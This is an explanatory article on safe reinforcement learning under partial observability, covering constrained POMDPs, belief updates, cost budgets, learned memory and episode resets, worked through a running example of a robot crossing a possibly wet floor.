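# Safe reinforcement learning in partially observable environments: observations, costs and episode resets

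## What defines the problem: states, observations, rewards, costs and episodes

Safe reinforcement learning in partially observable environments studies how a machine can learn a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm under a stated limit, when its sensors give it only partial information about its surroundings. Examples include a delivery robot that must avoid people using a noisy camera, and a program that schedules repairs for a bridge whose fatigue damage no inspection can measure exactly. Researchers usually model the problem as a constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP (CPOMDP). This model builds on a series of simpler ones, each of which adds something to the one before.

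The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and everything it acts on is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher the better the task is going. The agent is not told which action would have been right, so it has to find out by trying. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. A policy can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation, or it can assign probabilities to the actions and draw one at random according to them.

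The return is the total reward over a whole run. Because almost every run involves chance, the usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways a run could go. Most of the theory also multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted total if the run stopped at each step with probability 1 − γ. A discount factor of 0.99 then corresponds to runs that last a hundred steps on average.

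### From the Markov decision process to the constrained POMDP

The simplest model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and the discount factor γ. A state describes the environment completely enough that, given the current state and action, knowing past states does not improve the prediction of the next state or the reward. This is the Markov property. The outcome of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows which state it is in. With an infinite discounted horizon, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

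Real sensors rarely reveal the full state of the environment. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. Observations can also be incomplete without noise. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* that a perfectly sharp still image may not show the agent's speed or direction of travel.

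A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot directly observe the state. Instead, the agent receives an observation from a set O. The observation model Z(o | s) gives the probability of each observation o in each state s. The POMDP also needs a starting distribution ρ, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state, because the agent cannot see where it starts. The agent must rely on its history, which consists of all the observations and actions so far. From the history it can compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. A policy for a POMDP maps histories (or beliefs) to actions.

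The POMDP came out of operations research, the mathematics of industrial and logistical decisions. Åström (1965) gave an early treatment in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) presented the approach to artificial intelligence researchers in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, as a formal basis for planning problems that field already cared about. They found the existing algorithms highly inefficient and offered a faster one. Their longer 1998 paper sets out the theory starting from the MDP, and recent work on constrained POMDPs still cites it.

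Research on constraints developed separately from research on partial observability. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats a single controller with several objectives, and its publisher, Routledge, gives the examples of minimising delays and maximising throughputs. The controller sees the state and optimises one objective while keeping the others within limits. In *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) combined constraints with partial observability in an exact planning method. They explain that they could not simply reuse Altman's theory because it covers countable sets of states, whereas a POMDP rewritten in terms of beliefs has uncountably many. They credit Zhao and Swami with a constrained POMDP for radio spectrum sharing a year earlier, and they trace one special case, the quickest detection of a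 change in a signal, to work by Shiryaev in 1963.

A constrained POMDP adds two things to the POMDP: a cost function c(s, a), which measures how unsafe an action is in a state, and a budget d, which limits the expected cumulative cost. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, put all the parts into a single list of ten. In slightly simplified notation it reads

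(S, A, O, P, Z, r, c, γ, d, ρ).

Their states, actions and observations are finite in number, and reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1 at every step. The budget lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The upper figure is what an agent would accumulate by incurring the maximum cost of 1 at every step for ever (100, if γ is 0.99), so a looser limit would never bind. The task is to find a policy π that solves

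maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here Σ is the sum over all steps t from 0 onwards, and E is the expectation over the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any randomness in the policy. The search runs over every policy that maps histories to action probabilities. This set is very large because histories grow without limit.

The reward r and the cost c both depend on the true state, which the agent cannot fully observe. The agent must therefore keep the cost within a limit even though it cannot compute that cost when it chooses an action, and this causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

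### A robot and a wet floor

For example, suppose a robot has to get to the far side of a hall whose floor is wet with probability 0.3. A sensor reports "wet" or "dry" and is right 80% of the time, whether the floor is wet or dry. The robot can cross the floor, which earns a reward of 1, or take a detour, which earns 0.4. Only crossing a wet floor incurs a cost, which is 1. Each episode consists of one sensor reading and one choice, and the floor's condition is drawn again for the next episode. The cost budget is 0.12.

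| Element | Meaning | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | floor wet; floor dry; episode over |
| A | actions | cross; take the detour |
| O | observations | "wet"; "dry"; no reading |
| P | transition probabilities | either action leads to "episode over", which never changes |
| Z | observation model | the reading matches the floor with probability 0.8; no reading once the episode is over |
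| r | reward | 1 for crossing, 0.4 for the detour, 0 once the episode is over |
| c | cost function | 1 for crossing a wet floor, otherwise 0 |
| γ | discount factor | any permitted value, since the only choice falls at step 0 |
| d | budget | 0.12 |
| ρ | starting distribution | wet 0.3, dry 0.7 |

Crossing gives the same reward on a wet floor as on a dry one, so only the cost reflects the danger. The robot can incur this cost at most once per episode, so its expected cost is the probability that it crosses a wet floor. The budget allows an average of 12 wet crossings per 100 episodes. A robot that always crosses has an expected cost of 0.3, which is 2.5 times the limit. A robot that always takes the detour has a cost of zero and a reward of 0.4, and doesn't need its sensor. Better policies cross only some of the time, depending on the sensor reading.

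### One episode, from the first draw to the reset

At the start of an episode, the environment draws a state s₀ from ρ, which the agent does not observe directly. Suppose the floor is wet. The environment then draws an observation o₀ from Z(· | s₀), and in this case the sensor wrongly reads "dry". The agent chooses its action from a history that contains only this observation. Suppose it crosses. The environment computes the reward r(s₀, a₀) and the cost c(s₀, a₀) from the true state, so the agent receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, even though crossing was sensible given the reading. The environment then draws the next state from P and a new observation from Z. The toy episode ends here. In a longer task, the agent adds its action and the new observation to its history and chooses again, and this repeats until the episode ends.

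The objective above sums over infinitely many steps, even though the episode ends. To allow for this, Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that always yields a reward of zero, so the remaining steps add nothing to the sum. In a constrained problem, this state must also yield zero cost, as "episode over" does for the robot. If an accident ends the episode, the total cost therefore stops at 1, however reckless the policy was, because the agent cannot crash again.

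When an episode ends, an episodic reset draws a new starting state. The agent starts again with an empty history, but its policy retains what it has learned. Besides the agent's position, the reset may change the layout, object positions or dynamics, creating a new environment instance drawn from a distribution of possible ones.

In software, the loop usually consists of two commands. Muškardin and colleagues follow the conventions of OpenAI Gym, a widely used programming interface for such experiments. Their "reset" command puts the environment back to its start. Their "step" command carries out an action and returns the immediate reward, the new observation and a flag showing whether the agent has reached a goal. The agent never receives the state itself. Their work has no safety cost; a constrained version also has to return a cost at each step.

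The designer, the simulator and the agent have access to different parts of the problem. The designer writes the reward and cost functions and sets the discount and the budget. In simulated work, the designer also builds the environments, which fixes P, Z and ρ. The simulator, the program that stands in for the world during training, stores the current state and can compute the exact cost of any action. The agent has a list of its available actions and receives observations and, during training, rewards and costs, but it never receives the state.

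What else the agent knows at the start depends on the branch of the field. Kaelbling and colleagues study planning, where the agent has a complete and correct model of the world, including all the transition and observation probabilities, and lacks only the current state. Muškardin and colleagues study learning, and their agent initially knows only its list of actions. A planner for the wet-floor robot could use the 0.3 and 0.8 in the table to calculate the best policy before the first episode. A learner has to discover from experience, including some wet crossings, that crossing after a "dry" reading is usually but not always safe.

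Rewards and costs also give information about the true state. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 can infer that the floor was wet, whatever its sensor reported. In a longer episode that would be worth remembering, but Zaccaria and colleagues define the history as observations and actions only, so a policy in their sense cannot use rewards or costs, even though the training algorithm does. Leaving them out can be practical because computing the cost requires the true state, which may be unknown outside a simulator. If a cost signal will be available to the agent in use, the designer can include it in the observation.

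### Why cost stands apart from reward

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, give a practical reason for keeping safety costs separate from rewards. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, they must decide how heavily to weigh harm against task performance before knowing what behaviour that choice will produce. Hogewind and colleagues take this objection from earlier work by Ray and colleagues. They concede that a single signal could work in principle, since the "reward hypothesis" holds that one reward signal can express any behaviour a designer might want.

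The wet-floor robot shows how awkward that is, most plainly if its sensor breaks and it has no reading. Suppose each wet crossing subtracts w from the reward. Crossing then earns 1 − 0.3w on average and the detour earns 0.4, so the two are equal at w = 2. With any smaller penalty the robot always crosses, at an expected cost of 0.3, and with any larger one it never crosses. At w = 2 every mixture of the two actions has the same expected reward, so no penalty singles out the right mixture, whose expected cost is 0.12.

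With a budget of 0.12, the best policy has to randomise. The robot should cross with probability 0.4, which uses up the budget exactly (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) and earns 0.64 on average, while the detour alone earns 0.4. This is a simple example of Hogewind and colleagues' general observation that a deterministic policy may fall short of the optimum in a constrained POMDP.

A fixed penalty can also lead to more accidents when the environment becomes safer. Suppose the designer chooses w = 2.2, which keeps the blind robot on the detour. Then the building gets a little drier, and floors are wet with probability 0.25. Crossing is now worth 1 − 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.45, more than the detour, so the retrained robot crosses every time and its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.25. Under the budget, the limit would have stayed at 0.12, and the robot would have crossed 48% of the time, somewhat more often than before.

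The designer still has to make a value judgement. A budget that tolerates 12 wet crossings in a hundred but not 13 is as arbitrary as any penalty. But the designer now expresses that judgement as a limit on how often an unwanted event may happen, which is how people already think in many applications. In one example from Isom and colleagues, engineers want to minimise the lifetime maintenance costs of a bridge or an airframe while keeping the probability of failure to something like "no more than one in a million". In another, which concerns spectrum sharing, a secondary user of a radio band wants to send as many bits as possible while limiting the probability of interfering with the band's primary user. It is hard to say how many bits one collision is worth, but the parties can negotiate a tolerable collision rate.

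Many algorithms for constrained problems, including those of Hogewind and colleagues and Zaccaria and colleagues, multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. Training adjusts this weight, called the Lagrange multiplier (λ), so the designer doesn't have to choose it. λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls otherwise. The budget still limits the average cost, so a policy can meet it even if individual episodes go badly wrong.

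### The same problem under different definitions

Papers on this subject share a vocabulary more than they share a definition, and some of the differences change which policies count as safe.

In the seven-part definition of Isom and colleagues, r is a cost to minimise, such as a repair bill, so a reader who assumes it means reward, as in reinforcement learning papers, gets the sign wrong. Their c is the constrained quantity, as usual, but the seven parts don't include its limit, α, or the discount factor. More consequentially, their constraint must hold for every starting state, whereas Zaccaria and colleagues average over ρ. Averaged over floors, a robot that crosses only on a "dry" reading crosses a wet floor with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is half the limit. If the floor is wet at the start, the probability is 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

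Problem definitions also differ in whether they discount the cost. Hogewind and colleagues discount the reward in their objective but not the cost, which makes a large difference in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 uses a whole unit of their cost budget, but would use less than a hundredth of a unit if costs were discounted. Their safety critic, the learned function that predicts an action's future cost and steers the policy, is not entirely consistent with this, because it estimates the discounted sum of costs.

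Definitions also differ in how they treat observations and starting states, though these differences matter less. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the last action as well as the resulting state, which suits a robot that sees better after stopping to look. A definition with Z(o | s) can express the same thing by including the last action in the state, which makes S larger. Muškardin and colleagues instead start every episode in the same state and have each state always produce the same observation. The problem is still partially observable because different states can produce the same observation. In their example, a vending machine takes a coin, beeps and enters one of two internal states with different odds of dispensing tea or coffee. The beep is the same for both, so the agent can't tell from it which state the machine is in.

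Doan, Le and Ta (2025) depart furthest from the ten-part definition in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They call their problem safe reinforcement learning in a POMDP and define it by states, observations, actions, transitions, reward and discount. They include no cost function or budget, and no observation model to connect observations to states. They define safety using a set of states marked as unsafe in advance. A state in the set is a "safety violation". A state outside it is "undesirable" if at least one action there could lead into the set, and that action is unsafe. All remaining states are safe. The scheme is meant to let the agent explore freely in safe states and to check its actions only in the others, because a method that interferes everywhere can leave the agent stuck in a safe area far from the goal.

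The wet-floor robot fits these definitions if we add a state "has slipped" and mark it as unsafe. A wet floor is then undesirable, a dry floor is safe, and crossing a wet floor is an unsafe action. But nothing in the definitions corresponds to 0.12. They also depend only on whether an action *could* lead to a violation, so a one-in-a-million chance of slipping makes a state undesirable, just as a certain slip does. A cost function would weigh the two by their probabilities. To convert such a problem into a constrained POMDP, the designer can let c(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s into the unsafe set, but would still have to supply an observation model and decide how much cost to tolerate.

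In the experiments of Doan and colleagues, the agent observes almost the full state. It moves through small grid worlds with strips of lava between it and the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. It can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earns a reward only for reaching the goal. At every step it receives a colour image of the entire grid. Learning what the pixels mean is difficult, but the image shows both the lava and the agent's position. The experiments therefore test exploration near visible hazards, and an agent that did well in them might still do badly in a hall where it cannot tell whether the floor is wet.

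## How an agent acts without seeing the state

The simplest way to act without seeing the state is to treat the latest observation as if it were the state. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a robot that has to get from an office to a printer and may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall". The printer is east of one and west of the other. A robot that always takes the same action when it sees "hall" can get stuck, so it takes infinitely many steps on average. A robot that chooses at random eventually gets out. The best rule that uses only the latest observation goes east with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.59) and west otherwise, but it still wastes many steps. Finding the best such rule is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for large problems.

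Memory helps because the robot can work out which hall it is in from where it has been. In the worst case it needs the whole history. A sign at the entrance may show which of two identical corridors has a wet floor, and the robot may not need that information until a hundred steps later. No fixed number of recent observations is enough for every problem, so the constrained POMDP allows policies that depend on everything since the start of the episode.

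### The belief update

Storing an ever longer history is impractical, but an agent that knows the probabilities in the model can keep only its belief instead. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would improve its estimate of the current state or raise its expected reward.

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It computes its new belief b′ in three steps.

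1. Predict: for each possible next state s′, add up the probabilities of all the ways to get there, Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where the sum runs over the previous states s.
2. Weight: multiply each result by Z(o | s′), the probability of the observation in that state.
3. Normalise: divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In one line,

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

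This is Bayes' rule. The probability of s′ given the observation is the probability of the observation given s′, times the probability of s′ before the observation, divided by the overall probability of the observation. The divisor is the same for every s′, so the agent gets it by normalising the probabilities to sum to one. At the start of an episode there is no earlier step to predict from, so the agent weights the starting distribution ρ by the probability of the first observation in each state.

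Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and a wall leaves the agent where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east, and the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. It doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3, and normalising the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again, still without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although the agent has seen the same thing throughout, the sensible move has changed from east, which was right in two of the three possible starting squares, to west, because the agent is now probably in square 4.

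### Reward and cost as functions of the belief

Although the agent cannot compute the true cost of an action, it can compute the expected cost, by averaging over its belief:

c(b, a) = Σ b(s) c(s, a),  and likewise  r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a).

The objective and the budget are both expectations, so they depend only on the expected reward and cost given each history. The expected cost at step t, for example, is the expected cost given the agent's history, averaged over all the histories it might have by then. Given the history, the agent's choice of action adds no information about the state, because the policy chooses the action using only the history.

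The agent can also predict how its belief may change. If it takes action a with belief b, it receives observation o with probability Pr(o | b, a), and each observation leads to exactly one new belief. The constrained POMDP therefore becomes a constrained MDP whose states are beliefs, with the same budget d. This MDP is fully observable because the agent computes the belief itself. However, even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs, and the agent has to know P, Z and ρ.

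The wet-floor robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the probability of a "dry" reading on a wet floor is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability of a "dry" reading on a dry floor is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Once the sensor reads "dry", the probability that the floor is wet is 0.06/0.62, or 0.097. Once it reads "wet", the probability is 0.24/0.38, or 0.632. These probabilities are also the expected costs of crossing after each reading. With a budget of 0.12, the robot should always cross after "dry", which uses 0.06, and use the rest by crossing after a quarter of the "wet" readings. Its expected reward is 0.829, compared with 0.64 for the robot with the broken sensor.

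These calculations depend on the model being right. If the designer wrongly assumes that the sensor is right 95% of the time, the robot will estimate the danger after a "dry" reading at 0.022, less than a quarter of the true figure. It will also calculate that it can cross after 37% of "wet" readings and exactly meet the cost limit, but its actual expected cost will be 0.148, almost a quarter over the limit.

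### What a second reading is worth

Now let the robot read the sensor twice before it chooses.

| Readings, in order | How often they occur | Probability that the floor is wet |
|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 0.46 | 0.026 |
| dry, wet | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| wet, dry | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| wet, wet | 0.22 | 0.873 |

Two readings that disagree cancel out, and the belief returns to 0.3. A robot that acts only on the last reading cannot tell "dry, dry" from "wet, dry", although the floor is more than eleven times as likely to be wet in the second case. It has to treat both as a risk of 0.097, the same as after a single dry reading, so taking a second reading does not help it.

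A robot that remembers both readings can cross every time except after "wet, wet", when the budget allows one crossing in sixteen. Its expected reward is 0.876, compared with 0.829 for a robot without memory. The gain is modest, but it grows if the budget shrinks, because the robot then has to pick out the safest cases. With a budget of 0.012, a tenth of the original, the robot with memory can still cross after every "dry, dry" and earns 0.676, while the robot without memory can cross after only one "dry" reading in five and earns 0.474.

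The second look increases reward by 0.047 under the looser budget and 0.20 under the tighter one, so a robot with memory should take it if the time or energy it uses reduces reward by less than that. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Looking again is therefore another action, and a good policy takes it when the improved belief is worth the delay.

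The numbers in the table are correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If glare from a window causes a wrong reading, it will probably cause another a second later, so two "dry" readings are hardly better than one. The model can account for this only if the designer includes glare in the state.

### Substitutes for an exact belief

Exact beliefs become unmanageable in large problems. A floor with twenty tiles, each wet or dry, has over a million possible states, and in general a belief needs a probability for each. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller (1999) identified this as the main obstacle to learning with beliefs and used approximate beliefs instead. Most learning agents also aren't given P, Z and ρ, so they use something simpler in place of the belief.

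| What the agent acts on | What it keeps | What it loses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | what the sensors show now | everything earlier | no memory |
| Fixed window | the last few observations and actions, unaltered | anything older | a length chosen in advance |
| Recurrent memory | a summary of fixed size, updated at every step | whatever training did not teach it to keep | training on sequences, one step after another |
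| Attention-based memory | a stored sequence, from which the network picks what it needs | anything outside the stored sequence | computation that grows with the square of the length |
| Latent state of a world model | whatever helps to predict observations, rewards and costs | details that rarely affect the predictions, perhaps including rare hazards | a learned model as well as a policy |

A fixed window is the easiest to analyse. Zaccaria and colleagues treat each possible sequence of the latest l + 1 observations and the l actions between them as a state. They can bound the resulting error if old observations lose their influence fast enough. But the number of possible windows grows quickly with length. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are 640,000 possible windows of four observations and three actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an early way around this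 problem, McCallum's variable-length window, which had excellent results in a driving simulation.

Recurrent memory has the same form as the belief update: a network takes its old summary and the new observation, often with the last action, and produces a new summary. But training determines what the summary contains, and it need not represent probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) traces the modern version to Hausknecht and Stone, who in 2015 modified an agent that received several recent video frames at once. They gave it single frames and a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network. The modified agent did as well as the original and handled partial observability better. The 2026 paper also describes two weaknesses of recurrent networks. They have to process a sequence in order, which slows training, and they have to fit everything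 they remember into a summary of fixed size.

Attention avoids the fixed-size summary by giving the network access to the stored sequence. Transformers, which use attention, greatly changed language processing, but *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their effect on reinforcement learning as more modest. It attributes this to their lack of a recurrent structure and to computation that grows quadratically with sequence length. The paper also offers a theoretical justification for a simpler kind of recurrent network, with a linear update, that had already done well in practice.

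A world model comes closest to the original idea of a belief. The agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that model to track what it cannot see. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe a forerunner by Chrisman (1992), which learned a complete POMDP, including its hidden states, and then computed beliefs from it. Newer world models usually replace the list of states with a vector of numbers. The safe agent of Hogewind and colleagues, which learns from camera images, uses a model of this kind.

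A learned memory's contents depend on what the designer trains it to predict. Training a memory only to predict the wet-floor robot's reward would not teach it to retain the sensor readings, because they matter only for the cost. In a constrained problem, the designer therefore has to use the cost to train the memory as well as the policy.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, tested a memory trained this way on tasks where safety depended on the agent's past. For example, a simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit, and that average can't be read from its current state. They trained a recurrent network to tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones, using about 400,000 labelled trajectories per task, and gave the network's running summary to the policy. They aimed for 90% of trajectories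 to be safe. On three tasks (the walker, a hopper and a car driving in circles), the policy with the summary did better than an otherwise similar policy without it. But the policy without the summary still did decently on almost all tasks, so a memoryless policy doesn't always have the trouble it had with the wet floor. Low and Kumar think the policy without the summary may have picked up on indirect links between the current state and the past.

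### How well learned memory works

*Safe reinforcement learning in long-horizon partially observable environments* (Kovács, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, is an early study that combined memory with safety. Kovács added a limit on the cost per episode to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and built four simulations in which he could set how far back the relevant information lay. A feedforward network, with no recurrence or attention, did well when the agent had to process at most a few tens of steps. Recurrent and attention-based networks did better over longer periods, where the order of events mattered and looking back to a fixed position was not enough.

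Better memory did not solve the safety problem. Kovács had trouble keeping agents safe when reward and cost were correlated, meaning that rewarding actions tended to be harmful. Strict cost limits usually stopped the agent from exploring and left it with a poor policy, and in some environments this raised the cost in the long run.

Later work confirms that memory helps when an agent cannot see the full state. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares recurrent and memoryless agents that choose drug doses for simulated patients. Both kinds performed similarly when they could see the patient's full state. When observations were noisy and incomplete, the recurrent agents did much better, and the memoryless agents' results varied enormously across ten training runs. Since the task was the same in both conditions, the recurrent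 agents' advantage must be due to the noisy, incomplete observations.

Learned memory can still fail over very short periods. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2025) presents 32 simulated tasks for a robot arm, none of which has a safety cost. In one, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps, the cube disappears for five more, and the robot then has to pick the same colour from three, five or nine cubes. With three colours, an agent with an LSTM beat one without memory, but only when the reward gave it continuous feedback on its progress. With five or nine colours, both agents scored close to zero, although the delay was the same. The memoryless agent solved every task when it was trained with full information about the state, so the arm movements were not the obstacle.

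Cherepanov and colleagues found that larger models did no better. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, none of them designed for long memory. With nine colours, the models succeeded 6% to 15% of the time, while guessing would succeed 11% of the time. One model did well with three colours when it planned eight actions at a time, probably because it could choose a movement early and didn't have to remember the cue. Newer models may do better, but a recurrent or attention-based network doesn't guarantee that an agent remembers what it needs to.

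### Cost as information

If an agent receives its cost while acting, it can include the cost in its belief update by also multiplying the probability of each earlier state by the probability of receiving that cost in that state. The wet-floor robot then knows after a single crossing whether the floor is wet.

Suppose the robot has to go to the far side of the hall and come back over the same floor, after a single "dry" reading. If it never observes its cost and crosses both ways, its expected cost is 2 × 0.097 = 0.194. If it observes its cost after the first crossing, it can take the detour back whenever the floor was wet. That halves the expected cost to 0.097 and lowers the expected reward only from 2 to 1.94.

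Many algorithms give the policy only observations. They use the cost only during training, to fit the safety critic and adjust the Lagrange multiplier. Because training often takes place in a simulator where the true state is available, some methods also give that state to the critic. After training, the agent no longer needs the critic or the multiplier, so it can act in environments where the cost isn't measured.

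A policy that gets the cost as an input in training can fail if it doesn't get it in use. If the designer replaced the missing cost with a constant zero, the wet-floor robot would take every first crossing as proof that the floor was dry, and would always cross on the way back. Its expected cost would again be 0.194, twice what it was in training. Because a missing cost signal doesn't mean the cost was zero, the designer has to decide before training whether the agent will receive the cost in use.

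### Costs that the agent never observes

Sometimes an agent gets no cost signal even in training, for example when people know how to do a job safely but can't write down a cost function. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), the agent infers what is safe from 40 human demonstrations per task. It receives the reward for each action but never the cost.

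SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns from the reward as usual. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty instead, and the method caps its estimate of an action's value at that of a matched demonstrated state. This keeps the agent from pursuing high rewards in states the demonstrators never visited, while still giving it an incentive to return to familiar ones.

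Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a point-shaped robot or a car moves around hazards. They compared it with soft actor-critic, which optimized only for reward, not safety. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Cost, soft actor-critic | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, soft actor-critic | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
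| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Move in a circle | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The human demonstrators incurred no cost. SafeQIL lowered the cost on every task but never came close to zero, and it earned as much reward as the humans only on the circle task. Its cost on the button task also varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 73) that the average means little. Part of the difficulty is that 40 demonstrations leave out many harmless states, so an unfamiliar state is not necessarily unsafe.

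The agents in this experiment could also observe the full state, and hidden states would make the inference harder. Suppose a person can see whether the floor is wet and crosses only when it is dry, but a robot's sensor wrongly reads "wet" in a fifth of those crossings. If the robot learns from these demonstrations using only its sensor, it will have many examples of safe crossings after a "wet" reading, and no record that the person could see the floor was dry.

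Low and Kumar learn from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe instead of from demonstrations. They argue that people find it easier to recognise unsafe behaviour than to demonstrate expert behaviour in a complicated task. The labelled trajectories also give the agent examples of unsafe behaviour, which safe demonstrations can't do. But someone has to produce the unsafe trajectories first. In their experiments, an unconstrained agent generated them in a simulator and a script labelled them.

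### Clearing the memory at a reset

When an episode ends and the next begins in an unrelated environment instance, the agent has to discard its belief and start again from ρ. Otherwise it will apply its old belief to the new environment. Suppose the robot read "dry, dry" in the last hall and carries its belief of 0.026 that the floor is wet into the next. If it then reads "wet", the update gives 0.097, which means the floor is probably dry. Had it started from 0.3, the update would have given the correct figure, 0.632. The expected cost of crossing is therefore six and a half times the robot's estimate.

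Each substitute for the belief must be reset differently when a new episode starts. Zaccaria and colleagues start the history with the episode's first observation, so their window is shorter than usual for the first few steps. Low and Kumar set their recurrent network's summary to zeros at the start of every trajectory segment. An attention-based network must not attend to anything before the reset, and a world model has to start from a fresh latent state. Stored training data must also mark each reset. If a sequence runs across an unmarked reset, the network learns from connections between two unrelated halls.

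The policy's parameters, which survive the reset, store general facts about halls, such as how often floors are wet and how reliable the sensor is. The memory stores facts about the current hall. If a reset only returns the robot to the entrance of the same hall, with the same floor, clearing the entire memory discards useful information. The robot should clear its previous position but keep the information that the floor was wet.

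## Why episodes restart in new environment instances

Researchers use the word "reset" for three procedures. The simplest returns the agent to one fixed starting state, as the "reset" command of Muškardin and colleagues does. *Assured RL* (2020) uses the same procedure in its study of agents that learn not to bump into walls in a small grid. An agent that has not reached the goal after 100 steps returns to its starting position in the same grid.

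A reset can also draw a new starting state in the same environment. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes a minimal version of this for Atari games, a standard set of tests. The games are deterministic, so most software begins each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, which varies when the agent takes over but doesn't change the game.

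The most thorough kind of reset draws a new environment instance. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trains agents to navigate indoor scenes. Each episode starts in a randomly chosen scene, with a random starting position, direction and goal. Song tests the agents separately on new routes through familiar scenes and on scenes they have never seen, because an agent that knows one building well may still get lost in another.

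The first procedure returns the wet-floor robot to the entrance of the same hall. The second might put it at a different door of that hall, and the third puts it in another hall with its own floor.

### The instance as a hidden part of the state

At the start of each episode, the environment draws an instance m with probability p(m), then draws a starting state s₀ from that instance's starting distribution ρₘ. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses, uses this scheme. The instance stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent's objective is its expected return averaged over instances.

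This seems to require a new kind of model, with many POMDPs instead of one. But *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), an early treatment of such families, points out that a single POMDP can represent the whole family. The trick is to make the instance part of the state, so that a state becomes a pair (m, s). In the notation of the constrained POMDP,

ρ(m, s) = p(m) ρₘ(s),

P(m′, s′ | m, s, a) = Pₘ(s′ | s, a) if m′ = m, and 0 otherwise,

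Z(o | m, s) = Zₘ(o | s).

The reward and cost become r(m, s, a) and c(m, s, a), and the discount and budget stay the same. A thousand halls with 50 positions each make one POMDP with 50,000 states. Histories and beliefs work as before, except that the agent's belief now covers which hall it is in and its position there.

Under the second equation, no action can turn one hall into another, so the prediction step of the belief update never moves probability between instances. Only observations can do that. For example, the wet-floor robot's floor does not change between readings, so the two "wet" readings alone raised the probability of a wet floor from 0.3 to 0.873.

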